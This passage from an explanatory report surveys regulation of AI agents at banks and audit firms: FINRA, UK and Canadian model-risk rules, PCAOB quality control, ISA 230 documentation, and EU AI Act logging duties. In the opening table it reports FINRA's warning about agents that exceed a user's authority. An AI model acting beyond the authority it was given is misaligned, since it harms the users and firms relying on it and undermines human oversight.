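| FINRA annual oversight report, December 2025 | US brokerage firms | Warns of agents that exceed a user's authority; expects testing, monitoring and human oversight |
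| UK Prudential Regulation Authority principles, amended April 2026 | Models that inform business decisions at banks | Include AI models |
| Canadian model risk guideline, from May 2027 | Models at financial institutions | Explicitly covers AI |

Ren and colleagues conclude that US banks still have to oversee out-of-scope agents under their wider risk frameworks.

The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job but will make accounting stronger, according to Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*. The board's standard on audit firms' own quality control, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026, as Hagy (2026) reports in *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*. The 2024 evidence amendments left firms to decide whether a tool is suitable through their quality control systems, so an audit firm that adopts an agent should expect to assess it there.

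ISA 230, which applies in the UK and under the international standards, does not mention AI, but the FRC text lists the tools used among the factors that determine how much documentation an audit needs. An auditor who relies on an agent may therefore have to record more about how it worked than one who uses a calculator.

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and is applying it in phases, so a firm has to check when the rules apply to its type of system.

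An agent that prepares budgets or reconciles accounts isn't high-risk just because a bank uses it. Ren and colleagues note that even algorithmic trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A workbook agent that assessed whether individuals should get loans would need a closer look, because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

It is also unclear whether existing record-keeping rules cover an agent's prompts, search results and written reasoning. None of the texts in the survey prescribes a format for an agent's records. Two firms could advertise an audit trail even if one saves the workbook, the model version and the approvals and the other saves only a list of calls.
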